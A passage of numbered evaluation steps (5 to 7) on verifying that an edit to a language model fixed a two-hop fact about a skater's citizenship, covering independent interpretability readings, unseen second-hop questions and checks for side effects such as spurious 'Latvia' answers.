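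5. Repeat the reading that led to the diagnosis, and add one that the repair didn't train. LEGIBLE minimises the distance to a reference state, so a small distance afterwards shows only that the training worked. Patchscopes with an unedited decoder gives more independent evidence, as does checking whether putting Russia back at the bridge spoils the answer.
6. Test second hops and wordings that were absent from training. For the skater, these could include Latvia's capital, currency and head of state.
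7. Ask about other people's citizenship and about unrelated facts, and compare the answers with those of the unedited model. Count how often "Latvia" appears as a wrong answer, since a general tendency to output it can look like a successful repair.
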